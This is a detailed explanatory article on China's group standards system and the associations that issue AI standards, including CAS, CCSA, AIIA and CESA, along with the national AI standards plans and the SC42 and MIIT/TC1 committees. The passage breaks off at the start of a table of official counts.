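# The China Association for Standardization and China's other issuers of AI group standards

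## How group standards work in China

A group standard (团体标准) is a voluntary technical standard that a registered association, society or alliance in China publishes under its own name. Some English sources call it an association standard. The issuer does not need a ministry to approve the text. Issuers that publish standards or specifications for artificial intelligence include the China Association for Standardization (CAS), the China Communications Standards Association (CCSA), the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) and the China Electronics Standardization Association (CESA). Some of these documents cover "large models", the usual Chinese term for large pre-trained systems such as language models.

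The field is crowded because the law lets more than one body write group standards for the same technology. Article 18 of the Standardization Law (全国人大常委会, *中华人民共和国标准化法*, 2017) encourages learned societies, trade associations, chambers of commerce, federations and industrial technology alliances to write group standards, and it reserves no technical field for any of them. Article 20 adds state support for group standards that use home-grown technology in strategic emerging industries. An issuer has to stay within the business scope of its own charter, but two charters can cover the same technology.

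### The five levels of standards

The NPC Standing Committee's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2017)* (2017) lists five levels of Chinese standards: national, industry, local, group and corporate. "Corporate" is the English translation's term, and most writers call these enterprise standards. Two state bodies run the system. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) oversees standardization, and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) manages national standards.

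| Level | Who approves it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| National, mandatory (GB) | The State Council, or a body it authorises | Everyone |
| National, recommended (GB/T) | SAC | Nobody by itself |
| Industry | The ministry for the field, which then files it with SAC | Nobody by itself |
| Local | The provincial standardization authority, or a city's with the province's consent | Nobody by itself |
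| Group | The issuer | Members who agree to it, and others who adopt it |
| Enterprise | The company, alone or with other companies | The company that declares it |

Only mandatory national standards bind everyone. Under Article 25, nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that does not meet one. The law confines these standards to health, safety, national security, the environment and the basic needs of economic and social management. Ministries propose and draft them, while SAC decides whether a project may start and assigns each standard its number.

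Ministries issue industry standards, but since the 2017 revision of the Standardization Law these standards have all been recommended rather than mandatory. A ministry may write one only where no recommended national standard exists. For much of AI, the responsible ministry is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). It covers 28 industrial fields, according to SESEC's *Who is who in the Chinese standardization*, a guide from a European-funded project that follows Chinese standards policy.

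### What the law and the 2019 rules changed

The previous Standardization Law, which took effect in 1989, left associations little room to write standards. In *关于《中华人民共和国标准化法（修订草案）》的说明* (田, 2017), SAC director Tian Shihong gave the national legislature the official case for revising the law. He said the government led the writing of too many standards and restricted associations and companies too tightly, so there were too few useful standards.

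In March 2015 a State Council reform plan admitted group standards to the national system for the first time, and that June SAC's office picked 39 national associations to try them out. The 团体标准化发展联盟 (2017), an alliance of group standard issuers, recalled that low public recognition of their standards soon became a common problem for the pilot associations. The revised Standardization Law, in force since 1 January 2018, settled the legal status of group standards but could not make the public recognize them, and much of the later policy tries to build that recognition.

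On 9 January 2019, SAC and the Ministry of Civil Affairs issued detailed final regulations on group standards, replacing a trial version (ANSI, *China Releases Finalized Version of Management Regulation for Association Standards*, 2019). According to SESEC's summary of the main articles, issuers should focus on new technologies and business models and fill gaps left by other standards. The technical requirements in a group standard may not fall below those of mandatory standards (Article 12), and the state encourages issuers to exceed those of recommended standards (Article 13). The Anti-Monopoly Law applies if an issuer uses a standard to shut out competitors (Article 40).

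A group standard must meet a legal minimum but may exceed it by any amount. If it falls short, the authorities order the issuer to correct the text within a set time. If the issuer does not, a provincial or national authority can void the standard and announce this publicly.

In November 2026, SAMR voided T/CAPMA 9-2025, a standard for trading "sheep cashmere" issued by the China animal products circulation association. 李 (2026) reported in *市场监管总局依法废止《绵羊绒交易技术规范》团体标准* that the standard's central term conflicted with national standards on wool and natural fibres, and that the association had also broken procedure. Some traders had relied on the standard to sell processed sheep's wool as cashmere. The conflict over a definition suggests that SAMR checks terminology as well as minimum requirements. The case also shows that a voluntary standard can affect a market before any authority has reviewed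 it.

The designation of a group standard shows who issued it. In T/CESA 1436.1-2025, the T stands for *tuanti*, the Chinese word for "group", and CESA is the issuer's code. The serial number is 1436, the .1 marks the first part of a standard in several parts, and 2025 is the year of publication. CAS uses the code T/CAS and CCSA uses T/CCSA. Each issuer numbers its standards separately, so standards from different issuers can have the same serial number without being related. The designations of national standards begin with GB or GB/T and do not include an issuer's name. A standard's designation does not indicate its quality.

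### From proposal to the national platform

Issuers of group standards differ in whose proposals they accept. The 中国机械电子兵器船舶工业档案学会, an archives society for the machinery, electronics, arms and shipbuilding industries, accepts any proposal that at least three organisations or people submit together. The 广东省安全生产协会, a work-safety association in Guangdong province, accepts proposals only from members. A new national code for issuers, in force from 1 January 2027, requires at least three member organisations to lead each proposal, according to 中国科技网's *从“指南”到“规范” 新国标为团体标准化工作提出明确要求* (2026). Three non-member companies that wanted a common test for large models that answer customers' questions would then have to join an issuer before proposing it.

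They then file an application explaining why the market needs the standard and what it would cover. They can include a first draft, but don't have to. The archives society may also ask for a search report on existing standards or a plan for using the new one. Its secretariat checks that the papers are complete. In Guangdong, the association's standards office does this and then asks a panel of experts to judge whether the project is worth starting.

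Once the issuer approves the project, a working group drafts the text. Companies like to be named on a standard, and some issuers have charged them for it. The May 2026 draft of the new code, translated in SESEC's *Association Standardization* (2026), would make the issuer bear the cost of drafting and forbid charges for taking part, for being named as a drafter and for the standard's number. Official guidance from February 2022 already banned profiting from standards work more broadly.

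The draft standard then goes out for comment. The law calls for an open, transparent and fair process and for tests or other evidence behind the technical content. Under the draft code, small firms, consumers and foreign-invested companies that belong to the association take part on equal terms, and outsiders may join as observers, advisers or drafters. A technical review follows the comments. The aim is consensus, which the draft code defines as general agreement among members once the issuer has dealt with substantive objections. A vote may follow, but only on the basis of that consensus.

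Issuers approve their own group standards. The issuer's council, its secretariat or a special committee signs off the text, and the issuer numbers and publishes it. The issuer can bring the standard into effect the same day. The publication and effective dates are identical on the cover of T/CCSA 256-2019, 中国通信标准化协会's *绿色设计产品评价技术规范 光缆* (2019), a CCSA standard for judging the green design of optical fibre cable. Issuers are also responsible for the content of their standards and for the consequences of using them, as the 厦门市市场监督管理局 (2022), the market regulator of the city of Xiamen, told associations.

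The last step is publication on the national group standards information platform (全国团体标准信息平台), a public website where issuers register and post their procedures and standards. SAMR is responsible for the platform, and the China National Institute of Standardization, a state research institute, helps build and run it (卢, 2026, *《团体标准化 良好行为规范》国家标准宣贯会在京举办*). The law encourages but does not require issuers to publish there. Publication is therefore a form of disclosure and does not mean that an official has checked the content. Issuers still have good reason to use the platform, because a standard must spend two years there before it can become a national standard.

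By the end of August 2026, issuers had published more than 131,000 group standards, and 8,048 organisations had registered on the platform, according to 中国科技网. That is about 16 standards per organisation. The standards cover all 20 sectors in China's official classification of industries. Manufacturing accounts for 36.20% of them, and farming, forestry and fishing for 16.47%. The 131,000 total is cumulative, so it overstates the number in use. In the first half of 2026, a trial clean-up in five provinces and municipalities voided 6,671 standards that broke the rules.

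### How a voluntary text gains force

The quickest way for a voluntary group standard to become binding is for a company to declare that it uses the standard. Article 27 of the Standardization Law requires every company to publish the number and name of the standards it applies, including group standards. Its products and services must then meet the technical requirements of those standards, and Article 36 makes the company liable in civil law if they do not. A developer that declares a group standard for its large model therefore makes a promise that customers can enforce. Some local governments promote this. Shenzhen's *深圳市团体标准管理办法*, on 全国团体标准信息平台, encourages associations to get companies to adopt their standards as enterprise standards.

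The same principle applies to contracts and tenders, where the buyer makes the choice. If a bank specifies in a tender that the model must meet a certain group standard, bidders have to comply, even though the standard is voluntary for the industry as a whole. Government buyers can do the same, and Article 29 of the 2019 rules encourages ministries and local governments to use group standards in procurement, bidding, industrial policy and day-to-day administration. Because they are not required to do so, the effect depends on which standards officials know and trust. An issuer close to a ministry may have an advantage that is not written into the rules.

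Testing and certification also give companies a reason to follow a group standard. A laboratory needs a written method and a pass mark, and a group standard can provide both. Companies that pass advertise the result, which puts pressure on their rivals to take the same test. The guidance of February 2022, which SESEC (2022) published in English, urges issuers to combine standard-writing, inspection, testing and certification in a single working mechanism. This makes commercial sense, but one organisation may then write a test and have an interest in selling it. The guidance also proposes counting group standards when the state evaluates research projects, and it encourages universities and companies to give them more weight in awarding professional titles. These rewards can attract experts to standard-writing, but they can also lead to standards that nobody uses. The guidance also lists poor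 targeting and mediocre performance as problems.

The most formal route is conversion, in which the state adopts the text. The 2019 rules let an issuer apply to turn a successful group standard into a national, industry or local one. SAMR set out the procedure for recommended national standards in August 2023, in rules translated in SESEC's *Interim Provisions on Conversion of Association Standards into Recommended National Standards* (2023). The text must be technically advanced, have been on the platform for two years with good results, and come from an issuer that meets the national standard of good practice. The issuer applies with evidence from tests and use. An evaluation body then gathers experts, who judge how widely the standard is used, how much it costs to apply, what patents it involves and whether it would be accepted across the country.

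Under Article 11 of these rules, when group standards on the same subject compete for conversion into a national standard, SAMR and SAC choose the best one. An issuer that publishes first therefore starts the two-year period earlier but gains no right to have its standard converted.

Once a project passes, a national technical committee takes over the drafting, and the content should in principle stay the same. The committee can skip the preparatory stage and, where agreement is already broad, cut the comment period to as little as seven days. It has twelve months to submit the text for approval. The issuer gives up the copyright to the state, and the preface of the national standard names the group standard as its source. Even on this fast track, more than two years pass between the group standard and its national version, which is a long time for a standard on large models. In AI, then,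 a group standard may have most of its effect through declarations, tenders and tests, before it can be converted.

Conversion also doesn't make a standard mandatory. The result is a GB/T standard, which companies can ignore unless a contract or another rule requires it, and making it mandatory takes a separate decision. Such decisions may become more common. SAMR said in September 2026 that it would turn recommended standards that concern safety into mandatory ones during the five-year plan period to 2030, according to 每经网's *市场监管总局：将制修订不少于2万项国家标准* (2026). It plans to write or revise at least 20,000 national standards in that time, and at least 1,000 mandatory ones.

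## The China Association for Standardization compared with three other issuers

CAS (中国标准化协会) works on standardization in any industry, while the other three issuers each serve one field. CCSA works on communications, CESA on electronics and AIIA on artificial intelligence. The market regulator SAMR leads CAS, while the industry ministry MIIT guides CCSA and helped to set up AIIA.

### CAS and the market regulator

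CAS was founded in 1978. Chinese Wikipedia gives the month as September, with March as an alternative, and describes CAS as an academic society for people who work on standards. The same entry says the China Association for Science and Technology, the national federation of scientific societies, supervises CAS, whereas SESEC's guide to Chinese standards bodies says SAMR leads it and SAC guides it.

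The two accounts may describe different periods. The Wikipedia entry relies on reference books from 1992 and 2008, and SAMR has existed only since 2018. SESEC's account also fits the ownership of China Standardization (2023), a bimonthly English magazine that SAMR administers and CAS hosts with the China National Institute of Standardization.

SAMR, which leads CAS, also polices the other issuers' standards and has a say in which of them become national standards. CAS's closer tie to SAMR may give it an advantage over the other issuers, though the tie alone doesn't show that SAMR favours CAS's standards.

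SESEC's profile of CAS lists two activities: organising seminars and exchanges of experts, and publishing notices of national standards and related information. The list is incomplete because it omits CAS's own group standards, so the absence of AI is weak evidence that CAS does no AI work. SESEC's profile of CCSA does not mention AI either, although CCSA has had an AI committee since 2018. The CAS profile cannot be used to estimate how many AI or large-model standards CAS has published.

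The magazine better shows CAS's range. The issue for November and December 2023 covered city planning, green manufacturing, forensic science and e-sports at the Asian Games. For the same issue, CAS president Yu Xinli chaired a discussion among the standards managers of Huawei, ZTE, Tencent, Haier and Lenovo. They compared how their companies organise standards work, what they prioritise and what they find difficult. Huawei has more than 600 people working on standards full-time or part-time, with a team in each business unit and a central department for strategy.

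Yu also reported in China Standardization that by the end of May 2023, more than 420,000 companies had published 2.8 million enterprise standards on the public platform for them, covering 4.68 million kinds of products. In this view, standardization is a general management discipline and a language model is one product among millions, so CAS can bring together companies from almost any industry. Writing a good test for a large model takes more specialised knowledge, and the other issuers draw on organisations that work on AI all year.

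### The research institutes around the other issuers

CCSA is the most conventional standards body of the three. SESEC describes it as a general organisation for information and communications, with 11 technical committees and five special working groups. Its subjects include mobile networks, cloud computing, big data, quantum communications and cybersecurity. CCSA also does the work of two national committees, one for communications and one for communications services. It can therefore write group standards under its own name and draft national standards for the state, using much of the same expertise for both.

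AIIA is younger and depends more on a single institute. Four government bodies guided its founding in 2017: MIIT, the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, hosts the secretariat. By November 2024 the alliance had 1,102 Chinese and foreign members, according to SESEC's *Standardization at China Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA)* (2024).

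CAICT's influence reaches beyond the alliance. The World Internet Conference's *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (2025) lists Wei Kai under CAICT as a leader of its standards programme. SESEC reported that he is also secretary-general of MIIT/TC1, the ministry's committee for AI industry standards. In August 2026, 第一财经's *中国信通院牵头的大模型平台系列行业标准发布* (2026) carried CAICT's news that MIIT had approved a series of industry standards that CAICT had led the drafting of. They cover the platforms companies use to prepare data for large models, train and run the models, and manage computing power. Four of the standards took effect on 1 November 2026.

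Companies that join AIIA work with CAICT, which also drafts standards for the ministry to approve. This gives them a reason to take part even when an AIIA document has little force of its own, because they can learn early what CAICT considers a sound requirement and argue about it before a similar one reaches an industry standard.

CESA (中国电子工业标准化技术协会) is easy to confuse with the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), because their English names differ by one word. CESI is a state research institute, and MIIT guides its standards work. According to SESEC, CESI has 17 national technical committees and 14 working groups, on subjects from smart cities to AI. CESI also tests and certifies products, which CESA's published lists of standards do not describe as CESA services.

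CESI and CESA work on similar AI subjects. SESEC (2026) reported that CESI officials presented the work of SC42, the national subcommittee for AI standards, to a meeting of more than 400 people in December 2025. SC42's priorities that July included benchmarks for computing power and for large models, and CESA posted its own standard for testing language models in November. The same specialists may well contribute to both, but similar subjects don't prove that CESI runs CESA. The tie between AIIA and CAICT is firmer because CAICT hosts the alliance's secretariat.

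### What the issuers write about AI

CESA publishes its group standards in batches, each with a table of numbers, titles and short descriptions. Six of these tables, dating from May 2024 to February 2026, list 125 standards, only some of which concern AI. Over those 21 months, the serial numbers rose by about 160, from 1329 to at least 1488.

Much of the AI work is about hardware. CESA's *28项团体标准编号、名称、主要内容等一览表* (2026) opens with three standards for the machines that train and run large models:

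- T/CESA 1456-2025 covers "supernode" servers, in which many processors work together as one large computer. It sets requirements for the cabinet, the computing and switching nodes, the links between them, the power supply and the cooling.
- T/CESA 1457-2025 covers the small chips that connect AI processors to one another, including their interfaces, reliability and power use.
- T/CESA 1458-2025 sets out a protocol for links between accelerator cards, from the physical connection up to the exchange of data.

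If cards from two makers communicate through a shared protocol, a data centre can combine them or replace one supplier with another. The standard is voluntary, so chipmakers decide whether to adopt it, and one with a strong product may prefer to keep customers on a private protocol.

The same list also includes standards for AI models. T/CESA 1459-2025 describes the structure and functions of large models for government offices, and T/CESA 1460-2025 covers deploying language models. The hardware standards take effect one month after publication, but T/CESA 1459-2025 takes effect immediately.

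Other CESA standards cover the rest of a model's life cycle. T/CESA 1381-2025 sets requirements for judging the quality of AI data sets (CESA, *《智能医疗 跨队列数据处理平台 第5部分：队列数据共享接口模型》等24项团体标准编号、名称、主要内容等一览表*, 2025). T/CESA 1329-2024 is a guide to managing an AI model from design through checking, deployment and monitoring to withdrawal (CESA notice, 31 May 2024). T/CESA 1436.1-2025 gives testing organisations a framework for testing language models, covering the abilities to test, the tasks, the measures and the methods (CESA, *13项团体标准编号、名称、主要内容等一览表*, 2025).

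That mixture is typical. CESA's list of 38 standards, posted in March 2025, begins with tests for car chips and a method for calculating the carbon footprint of backup power supplies. CESA's *15项团体标准编号、名称、主要内容等一览表* (2026) covers operating systems, databases and the measurement of user experience. One of its entries is for vector databases, which store text and images as lists of numbers so that software can find similar items. Many companies use them to supply language models with documents, so it is hard to separate AI from ordinary software, and any count of CESA's AI standards depends on how one separates them.

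CCSA has a separate committee for AI, TC602 (the Artificial Intelligence Technology and Standards Promotion Committee), which began work in March 2018. It studies where standards are needed and brings companies together in telecommunications, finance, cars and other industries, according to SESEC's *CCSA/TC602 and MIIT/TC1 Deepen Collaboration for AI Standards and its Applications*. It also works on security governance. Judging by its name and tasks, the committee focuses on preparing and promoting standards, and it coordinates closely with MIIT/TC1. CCSA also continues its older work, which includes a group standard on the green design of optical cable.

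AIIA covers the widest range of AI subjects. In November 2024 it had 36 working groups and committees: 11 for technologies such as chips and model platforms, 15 for industries such as medicine, energy and tourism, and 10 for matters such as ethics, data and open source. SESEC lists dozens of technical specifications then in progress, including tests for speech models, safety requirements for large models in finance, and requirements for AI agents that do investment research. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, often by using other software.

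Many AIIA specifications combine technical requirements with a method of evaluation, and the alliance has tests to match. "Fangsheng" is its benchmark for large models, and AI SHPerf measures AI hardware and software together. By November 2024 the alliance had started more than ten standards for AI SHPerf and finished drafts of seven. AIIA also tests models for safety and advises companies on complying with the rules for generative AI services. Companies save effort by getting the specification, the test and the advice from one alliance, but this arrangement gives AIIA an interest in specifications that require testing.

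### Whether AIIA issues group standards

AIIA's legal position is less clear than its influence. The Standardization Law lets industrial technology alliances write group standards, but the issuer has to be a registered organisation. SESEC names the alliance's government backers and its host but does not mention whether it is registered. It calls some AIIA documents association standards, including a series on software engineering with AI, and many others technical specifications. The label "association standard" doesn't settle AIIA's status, because an English summary may use the term loosely.

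AIIA avoids the problem in some of its work by starting standards projects at other bodies. Its group on AI for science, which has more than 60 companies, started projects on materials, chemicals and research assistants at CCSA and at a national working group on smart computing. Any text that CCSA adopts becomes a CCSA group standard, whoever wrote the first draft.

Registration matters most for conversion into a national standard, because an unregistered alliance must first find a registered issuer for its specification. Buyers can still write the alliance's specification into a contract or a test. For a developer whose customers want a Fangsheng result, whether AIIA is registered may hardly matter.

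CAICT's own releases need the same careful reading. In July 2024 the bank CIB announced that CAICT had released a large-model standard for banking, with CIB as a core co-author. The standard covers uses such as customer service, fraud prevention and auditing. CIB's *China’s First Standard for Large Models in the Banking Industry Released* (2024) presents it as a benchmark for judging models, but CIB had an interest in promoting a standard it helped write. CAICT is a research institute, not an association, so its release alone would not make the text a group standard.

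### Two routes to international standards

CAICT takes AI standards abroad mainly through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The ITU's study group for multimedia met in Rennes, France, from 15 to 26 April 2024 and approved six new projects under CAICT's lead. SESEC gives their subjects:

- criteria for benchmarking foundation models, meaning large models that serve as a base for many uses;
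- retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers;
- AI agents built on large models;
- AI systems that write computer code;
- the management of resources on AI cloud platforms;
- the supply of data for large models.

The meeting approved only the start of work on these standards, and other countries' experts can still change the drafts or object to them. But the organisation that leads a project usually writes the first draft, and later debate tends to start from that text.

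SESEC describes these projects as exports by AIIA, although CAICT led them. There is little separation between the two in practice, and SESEC also counts the project on code among the results of AIIA's software engineering group. AIIA supplies companies and technical proposals, and CAICT takes them to the ITU. AIIA also works through IEEE, the international engineers' association, where it has helped start a standard for AI development tools.

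SESEC links the projects to China's AI standards guidelines of June 2024, which call for participation in more than 20 international standards by 2026. The Rennes meeting took place two months before the guidelines came out, so CAICT was already pursuing this course and the final document cannot have prompted the proposals. SESEC, which works for European standards bodies, sees AIIA's activity as a possible challenge to Europe's ambitions and advises Europeans to take part in the alliance. That purpose may affect its judgement that AIIA is among the most influential organisations in Chinese AI standards, but the range of projects supports the judgement.

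An association's text needs national backing to reach the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), because SAC represents China in both. CESI does much of the technical work in electronics. According to SESEC, its national committees and working groups correspond to 55 international ones. In 2023 CESI hosted the launch of a Chinese expert committee for joint ISO and IEC work on information technology, as China Standardization reported. The secretariat of the international subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces opened at the same event.

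CESA could benefit from this route if its experts also sit on CESI's committees, but a T/CESA number gives a standard no special access. CAS's connections are more personal. Former heads of ISO, IEC and the ITU serve alongside CAS's president as consultants to the editorial committee of its magazine's publisher. These contacts may help CAS organise exchanges, but leading a technical project takes engineers who can defend a draft through years of meetings.

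China's international work on AI has grown well beyond the six projects. By November 2026 the country was leading the drafting of 78 international AI standards, in areas including data governance and human-machine interaction, according to 南方网's *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准，涉及数据治理、人机交互等关键领域* (2026). This is a national total, so it doesn't measure any one association's success.

### A generalist among specialists

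CAS is the generalist of the four, and the others specialize to very different degrees. Only AIIA confines itself to AI, though its groups cover areas from chips to tourism. CESA covers an entire industry and has published standards for packaging and eyesight in the same batch as a test for language models. CCSA's field ranges from cables to cloud computing. So a customer who sees T/CESA or T/CCSA on an AI standard can't assume that AI is the issuer's main business.

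The issuers differ more clearly in technical support. CCSA has a permanent AI committee, AIIA has CAICT's support, and CESA's hardware standards show steady work in a narrow technical area. CAS has a close tie to the regulator and can, in principle, draw on a broad membership. These are useful for subjects that cross industries, such as how a company should manage its use of AI, but less obviously useful for a protocol between accelerator cards.

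In the table, a dash marks a point that SESEC's profiles and the issuers' lists of standards leave open.

| | CAS | CCSA | AIIA | CESA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | SAMR, with guidance from SAC | MIIT guides its work | Four state bodies; CAICT hosts the secretariat | — |
| Field | Standardization in general | Information and communications | AI | Electronics and information technology |
| AI committee | — | TC602, since March 2018 | 36 groups and committees in November 2024 | — |
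| Numbering | T/CAS | T/CCSA | — | T/CESA |
| Typical AI subjects | — | AI in telecommunications, finance and cars; security governance | Model tests, agents, uses in particular industries | Servers, chip links, data sets, language models |
| Testing services | — | — | Fangsheng, AI SHPerf, safety tests | Test method for outside testing organisations |

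## The national AI standards plans of 2018, 2020 and 2024

China has had three national plans for AI standards. CESI, the research institute under MIIT, wrote the first as a white paper in January 2018. The other two were government guidelines, which five bodies issued in August 2020 and four issued in June 2024. Each plan divides AI into subjects and lists the kinds of standards China needs. None of the plans is itself a standard or places a duty on companies.

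### CESI's part in each plan

CESI led the 2018 plan. The title page of CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2018) lists CESI as the "compiling unit" and a department of SAC as the "guidance unit". The Chinese edition, *人工智能标准化白皮书（2018 版）* (2018), also credits 29 other organisations, including Tsinghua University, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese arms of IBM and Intel. SESEC said in 2020 that people saw the white paper as the report of a professional institute and could use it only as a general reference. English readers could easily take it for government policy, however, because an editor's note to Ding's *Excerpts from China’s ‘White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization’* (2018) calls it SAC's white paper.

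In the same month, SAC approved a National AI Standardization General Working Group, with its secretariat at CESI, to draft China's plans for AI standards and coordinate the committees that write the standards. CESI argued in the white paper that coordination was urgent because each technical committee worked only within its own field.

Five bodies issued the 2020 plan, *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards*: the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), MIIT, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Science and Technology. CESI was not an issuer, but its staff probably took part, since the General Working Group was responsible for drafting such plans and SESEC described the new framework as a refinement of CESI's. This evidence is indirect and doesn't show that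 CESI led the work.

CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021) then turned the 2020 framework into a list of standards. The General Working Group and SC42, the national AI subcommittee, officially guided that edition. CESI hosts both secretariats, so it was working largely under its own guidance. CAICT, the institute behind AIIA, was one of the contributors.

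There is better evidence that CESI helped with the 2024 guidelines. SESEC (2024) listed them, while they were still a draft, among the MIIT documents that SC42 had supported. But MIIT's science and technology department wrote the draft, and MIIT issued the final text with the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission and SAC. "CESI-led" is therefore accurate only for the 2018 plan, and "CESI-supported" is closer for the 2024 one.

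One change between the two versions may have weakened CESI's position. In the January draft of MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), the General Working Group was to guide companies and research institutes in building the new system. The final text omits the group and contains a broader commitment to "establish and improve" technical organisations for AI standards. Six months later, MIIT set up its own committee, MIIT/TC1, whose secretary-general comes from CAICT. The new wording is consistent with that decision but doesn't prove that MIIT had already made it.

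The government's backing matters because two of the guidelines' issuers, SAC and MIIT, also control the approval of standards. A committee that proposes a subject from the guidelines can therefore expect more favorable consideration. The 2024 guidelines are the main guiding document for SC42's work, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). They affect companies only later, through standards that are mostly voluntary.

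### What changed between the frameworks

| | 2018 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | CESI white paper | Guidelines from five government bodies | Guidelines from four government bodies |
| Main parts | Six | Eight | Seven |
| Part on safety | Safety and ethics | Security and ethics | Safety and governance |
| Large models | No category | No category | A category of their own |
| Group standards | No place in the list of standards | One mention, in the opening | No mention |
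| Targets | 31 urgent standards, no date | Preparatory work on more than 20 standards by 2021; a first version of the system by 2023 | More than 50 new national and industry standards, more than 1,000 companies and at least 20 international standards by 2026 |

All three frameworks run from shared foundations, such as terminology, through hardware and software to products and uses in particular industries. The 2020 guidelines split the key technologies into two parts and named 16 fields of use, including courts, public security and games. The 2024 guidelines put the technologies in one part again and gave manufacturing its own part, under the official phrase "new-style industrialization". The January draft had listed manufacturing as only one of many uses. The final version covers each stage from design and pilot testing to marketing, and calls for standards that connect large models to production-line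 data in the raw materials industry.

Large models changed the technical content most. In 2020 the plans for language technology still dealt with the separate steps of older software, such as splitting text into words and labelling parts of speech. In MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), large models have their own category, which covers training, deployment and inference, meaning the running of a trained model. The category asks for four kinds of standards:

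- general technical requirements;
- measures and methods for evaluating models;
- ways to judge how mature a model service is;
- ways to evaluate the content that models generate.

In 2025, SC42 covered the first three with the three parts of one national standard, GB/T 45288. Large models also shaped other categories. The section on AI agents centres on agents built with general-purpose models, and the section on services includes platforms that rent out access to a model. Embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world, also received a category. The categories for quantum computing, brain-inspired computing and virtual reality disappeared.

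Safety has had its own part from the start, but at first it had little weight in the work programme. CESI's 2018 diagram showed safety and ethics as a column beside all the other parts, because they applied to everything. Yet only one of the 31 standards that CESI called urgent concerned safety, while seven concerned voice interaction. The 2020 guidelines were more detailed, with six kinds of security standards. They suggested products such as smart door locks and speakers as early candidates, and put ethics in a separate category focused on fields such as healthcare, transport and emergency rescue.

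The 2024 plan moved ethics from its own category into governance, which also covers the reliability and traceability of AI systems. The new text is more specific about ethics than the old one, with standards for fairness, explainability, ethical risk assessment and ethics reviews, so the move was not obviously a retreat. It also adds labels that identify AI-generated content. The change from "security" to "safety" in the English headings means little, because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both.

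SC42 does only part of this safety work. CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025) assigns the security of generative AI and the labelling of its content to TC260, the national cybersecurity committee. SC42's parent committee deals with trustworthiness and management. In October 2025, SC42's trustworthy AI group brought out a national standard for judging how well an organisation manages AI risk. The standard's description of the risk process comes from an international standard, but its grades and numerical scoring method are original.

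That December the group discussed a national standard on the risks of generative AI. SESEC reported that the standard's main drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, were also contributing to an international document on the subject. Many Chinese experts wanted to publish the national version first, to gain an early lead in shaping the field.

### Where group standards fit

In 2018 CESI's long list of AI standards had a column for national and industry numbers but none for group standards, because the revised Standardization Law had been in force for only a few weeks. The opening of the government's 2020 guidelines lists, as one purpose, guiding the writing, revision and coordination of "AI national standards, industry standards, and group standards", but the goals give associations no specific task.

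The 2024 guidelines don't mention group standards. Their target of more than 50 new standards covers only national and industry standards, so a T/CAS, T/CCSA or T/CESA standard counts towards it only if a state body later turns it into one of these. The guidelines mention industry associations once, as trainers who explain AI standards to companies. CAS, which organises seminars across all industries, could do that job without writing any AI standards.

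In practice, group standards have a larger role than the plans give them. In SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025), the output of SC42's chip and system group includes four T/CESA standards. Each has a later national standard on much the same subject:

| Subject | Group standard | National standard |
|---|---|---|
| Performance tests for AI servers | T/CESA 1169-2021 | GB/T 45087-2025 |
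| Virtualization and scheduling of computing devices | T/CESA 1228.1-2022 | GB/T 45401.1-2025 |
| Distributed computing | T/CESA 1228.2-2022 | GB/T 45401.2-2025 |
| A common interface for different AI processors | T/CESA 1303-2023 | GB/T 45280-2025 |

The gaps of two to four years suggest that SC42's experts try out a subject as a group standard and then take it to the national level. The titles alone don't show whether the experts used the official conversion procedure or wrote new texts. But the list shows that CESA works closely with a committee whose secretariat is at CESI, which is stronger evidence of a tie than the two organisations' similar subjects.

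In a newer case, SC42 released a group standard in January 2025 for judging how well a company uses AI, covering matters such as strategy, resources and management. By October it had a national project on the same subject, led mostly by Chinese companies such as Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. Conversion requires a two-year wait, so this must be an ordinary national project that builds on the earlier text. Having experts on the right national committee may therefore matter more to an issuer than qualifying for conversion.

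### SC42 and MIIT/TC1

SAC approved SC42 in March 2020 as the Chinese counterpart of the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, which has the same number. Fan Kefeng, a vice president of CESI, is secretary-general of SC42's parent committee. In July 2025 SC42 had 62 expert members, 602 company members and 27 working groups. It formed 12 of the groups in 2024, ten of them for particular industries. This matches the 2024 guidelines' emphasis on putting AI to use.

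Many of SC42's new projects are national technical guidance documents (code GB/Z), which take less time to write than full standards. By December 2025 it had nine under way on AI agents, including how agents identify themselves, find one another and call outside tools. Experts at the meeting said that some of these documents could later become recommended or even mandatory national standards. SC42 can therefore issue its own guidance quickly on immature technology, where group standards should have their main advantage.

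MIIT/TC1 is younger but has grown quickly. A year after its founding in December 2024, it had more than 800 member organisations and eight working groups, according to SESEC. CCSA is linked to the committee through Wen Ku, who chairs CCSA and advises MIIT/TC1, and AIIA is linked to it through CAICT. CESI appears to name itself as a vice-chair organisation of MIIT/TC1. If it is one, CESI and CAICT are partners on the committee as well as rivals.

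CAICT used this position with a benchmark for embodied AI, where the same technical work supported a ministry standard, an international proposal and a testing service. MIIT/TC1 finished the text as an industry standard in 2025, and the ITU accepted the subject as an international project. CAICT's AI institute also ran a first round of tests based on the standard, with six companies and nine real-world scenarios.

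In principle, SC42 writes national standards and MIIT/TC1 writes industry standards, but SC42's groups also draft industry standards, including one on collecting data for embodied AI. SESEC expects the two committees to interact more and possibly compete. Companies can join both, and a large developer has good reason to, since either committee could write the standard its customers later ask for.

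### The targets for 2026 and the official counts

The published totals look far above the 2024 targets, but they count different things.

| Date | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 83 national and 53 industry standards | Published AI standards, whatever their year |
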